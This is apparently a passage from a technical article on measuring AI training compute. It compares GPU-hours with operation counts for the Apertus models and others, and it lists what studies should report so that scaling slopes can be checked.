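Even on the same type of chip, GPU-hours and operations can give very different comparisons. *Samples, Sources, Space* (2026) describes image models of the brain's microscopic structure, also trained on GH200s. Their pretraining took 315,973 GPU-hours and 9.4 × 10²² operations. The Apertus run used 19 times as many GPU-hours but 72 times as many operations. The brain models' pretraining performed far fewer operations per GPU-hour, with a utilisation of about 8% if it used 16-bit arithmetic.

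### How the Apertus developers shortened the run

The per-update figures explain the speed of the run. An update takes about 5.7 seconds at the measured speed, with batches of 16.8 million tokens on 4,096 GPUs. Halving both the batch and the number of GPUs leaves that time about the same, because each GPU has the same amount of work. The 1.16 million updates therefore take at least 76 days.

If the developers had kept the smaller batch and the 2,048 chips throughout, training on the same 15 trillion tokens would have required 1.79 million updates and taken about 117 days. Doubling the batch size and the number of chips saved about 41 days. Total operations would have been the same either way, and GPU-hours nearly the same, so neither measure reflects the time saved.

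When the batch size is fixed, adding GPUs speeds up training less than proportionally. The developers tested one batch size on 32 to 4,096 GPUs. With 4,096, each GPU had about 80% of the throughput it had with 32, so using 128 times as many GPUs made training only about 100 times faster. Training used a quarter more GPU-hours, but the number of operations stayed the same.

### Repeating the estimate with a second measure

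A second measure can also add information about a slope, as with the two Apertus models. Both were trained on 15 trillion tokens, but the 8B model used batches half the size of the other model's. The last column gives the result of applying the conversion rule to a hypothetical degree of 12 on total operations.

| Measure | Apertus 8B | Apertus 70B | Ratio | Implied degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
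| Operations per pass, one token | 1.72 × 10¹⁰ | 1.50 × 10¹¹ | 8.7 | 12 |
| Operations per update, final batch | 4.3 × 10¹⁷ | 7.5 × 10¹⁸ | 17.4 | 15.8 |
| Total training operations | 7.7 × 10²³ | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 8.7 | 12 |
| GPU-hours at the measured speed | 0.6 million | 5.8 million | 9.6 | 12.5 |

Operations per pass give the same degree as total operations only because both models were trained on the same amount of data, so we can't tell from this family alone whether it matters which of the two measures is used. GPU-hours give a slightly higher degree because the larger model used its chips a little less efficiently. Operations per update give a much higher degree only because of the choice of batch size.

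If the two measures give similar slopes across a varied sample, the conclusion doesn't depend on the choice between them. If the slopes differ, the researcher should find out which factor in the calculation varies with model size, usually the length of training, the batch size or the utilisation. A better fit is a poor reason to choose a measure, because a measure can fit well and still be wrong for the question being studied.

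Some papers already report two measures. *PhiJEPA* (2026), which presents a method for learning from unlabelled images, gives both GPU-hours and operations because the ratios between methods differ depending on the measure. Its method took 102 GPU-hours, compared with 225 for I-JEPA, an established method. The paper gives an estimate of about 248 GPU-hours for another competitor, DSeq-JEPA, but states that only a direct count could establish the difference in operations.

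### What to report

Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asks researchers to report compute consistently, partly so that others can separate the effect of scale from the effect of better algorithms. A single total isn't enough for that, because readers can't check it or convert it. For each model, a study should give:

- total and active parameters, and the operations in one forward pass, with the image size or sequence length
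- batch size, number of updates and number of examples or tokens for each stage of training, including any changes during the run
- total operations, and which stages, earlier models and discarded runs they include
- the counting convention: whether a multiply-add counts as two operations, and whether the count includes attention, the vocabulary and recomputation
- the type and number of processors, the hours, the number format and the rated speed
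- utilisation, and whether the hours behind it include restarts and downtime
- where each figure came from, and how uncertain it is.

*Samples, Sources, Space* comes close to this in one paragraph. It gives the hours, updates and operations, counts a multiply-add as two, lists the minor calculations it leaves out, and excludes data loading and abandoned runs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* is a good example for utilisation because it reports the figure with and without the effect of restarts.

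Anyone who fits a slope should report the compute measure used, the number of models, any assumed floor on the error or loss, and the slope on the other measure for the same models. They should also make the compute figures for individual models available as data, so that others can repeat the fit with a different convention.

Developers should repeat these details with every release. Islam and Zaman found that OLMo 3, an open-source model, scored the same overall as OLMo 2 but lost the credit OLMo 2 had received for reporting final training compute. They gave credit for earlier documentation only when the new release stated that it still applied, a good rule for anyone filling gaps in a dataset.

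### Signs of a badly chosen measure

**The figures follow different conventions.** The cell-microscopy paper found that a published operation count was about half the true number, as happens when someone counts a multiply-add as one operation instead of two. Calculating quantities with known limits is a quick test for such mismatches. A utilisation above 100%, or a power draw of 833 watts from a chip limited to 660, means that two figures are incompatible.

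The brain-scan study does not use parameter counts as a measure of compute, and its reconstructions show why. The larger version of a model called BrainLM has about 8.5 times as many parameters as the smaller one (111 million versus 13 million), but it took about 250 times as many training operations. Operations per example wouldn't have been a safe substitute either. A model called BrainMASS needs 1/47 as many operations per example as the smaller BrainLM, but its training took 3.3 times as many operations in total.

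A count of processors doesn't measure compute used, which also depends on how long they run. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) examined 240 language-processing papers that reported their GPUs. The papers differed so much in what they reported about training time and number of runs that the figures generally couldn't be combined into GPU-hours without extra assumptions. The study therefore uses the type and number of GPUs and calls the result capacity rather than "compute", a label many readers would have accepted even though it was wrong.

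A slope has no unit to show which measure of compute it is based on. "Performance grows with the twelfth root of compute" could refer to operations per pass, total operations or GPU-hours. The same models can give a twelfth root on one measure and a sixth root on another, so readers can't compare the slope with those from other studies unless they know the measure.

Some projections use a different compute measure from the fit they are based on. The popular account of the ImageNet study did this when it paired a ninth-power fit with a projected cost of $100 billion. Readers can check for this problem by recalculating the projection from the starting cost, the improvement and the published exponent. If the result is far from the published projection, the researchers probably changed measures between the fit and the projection.
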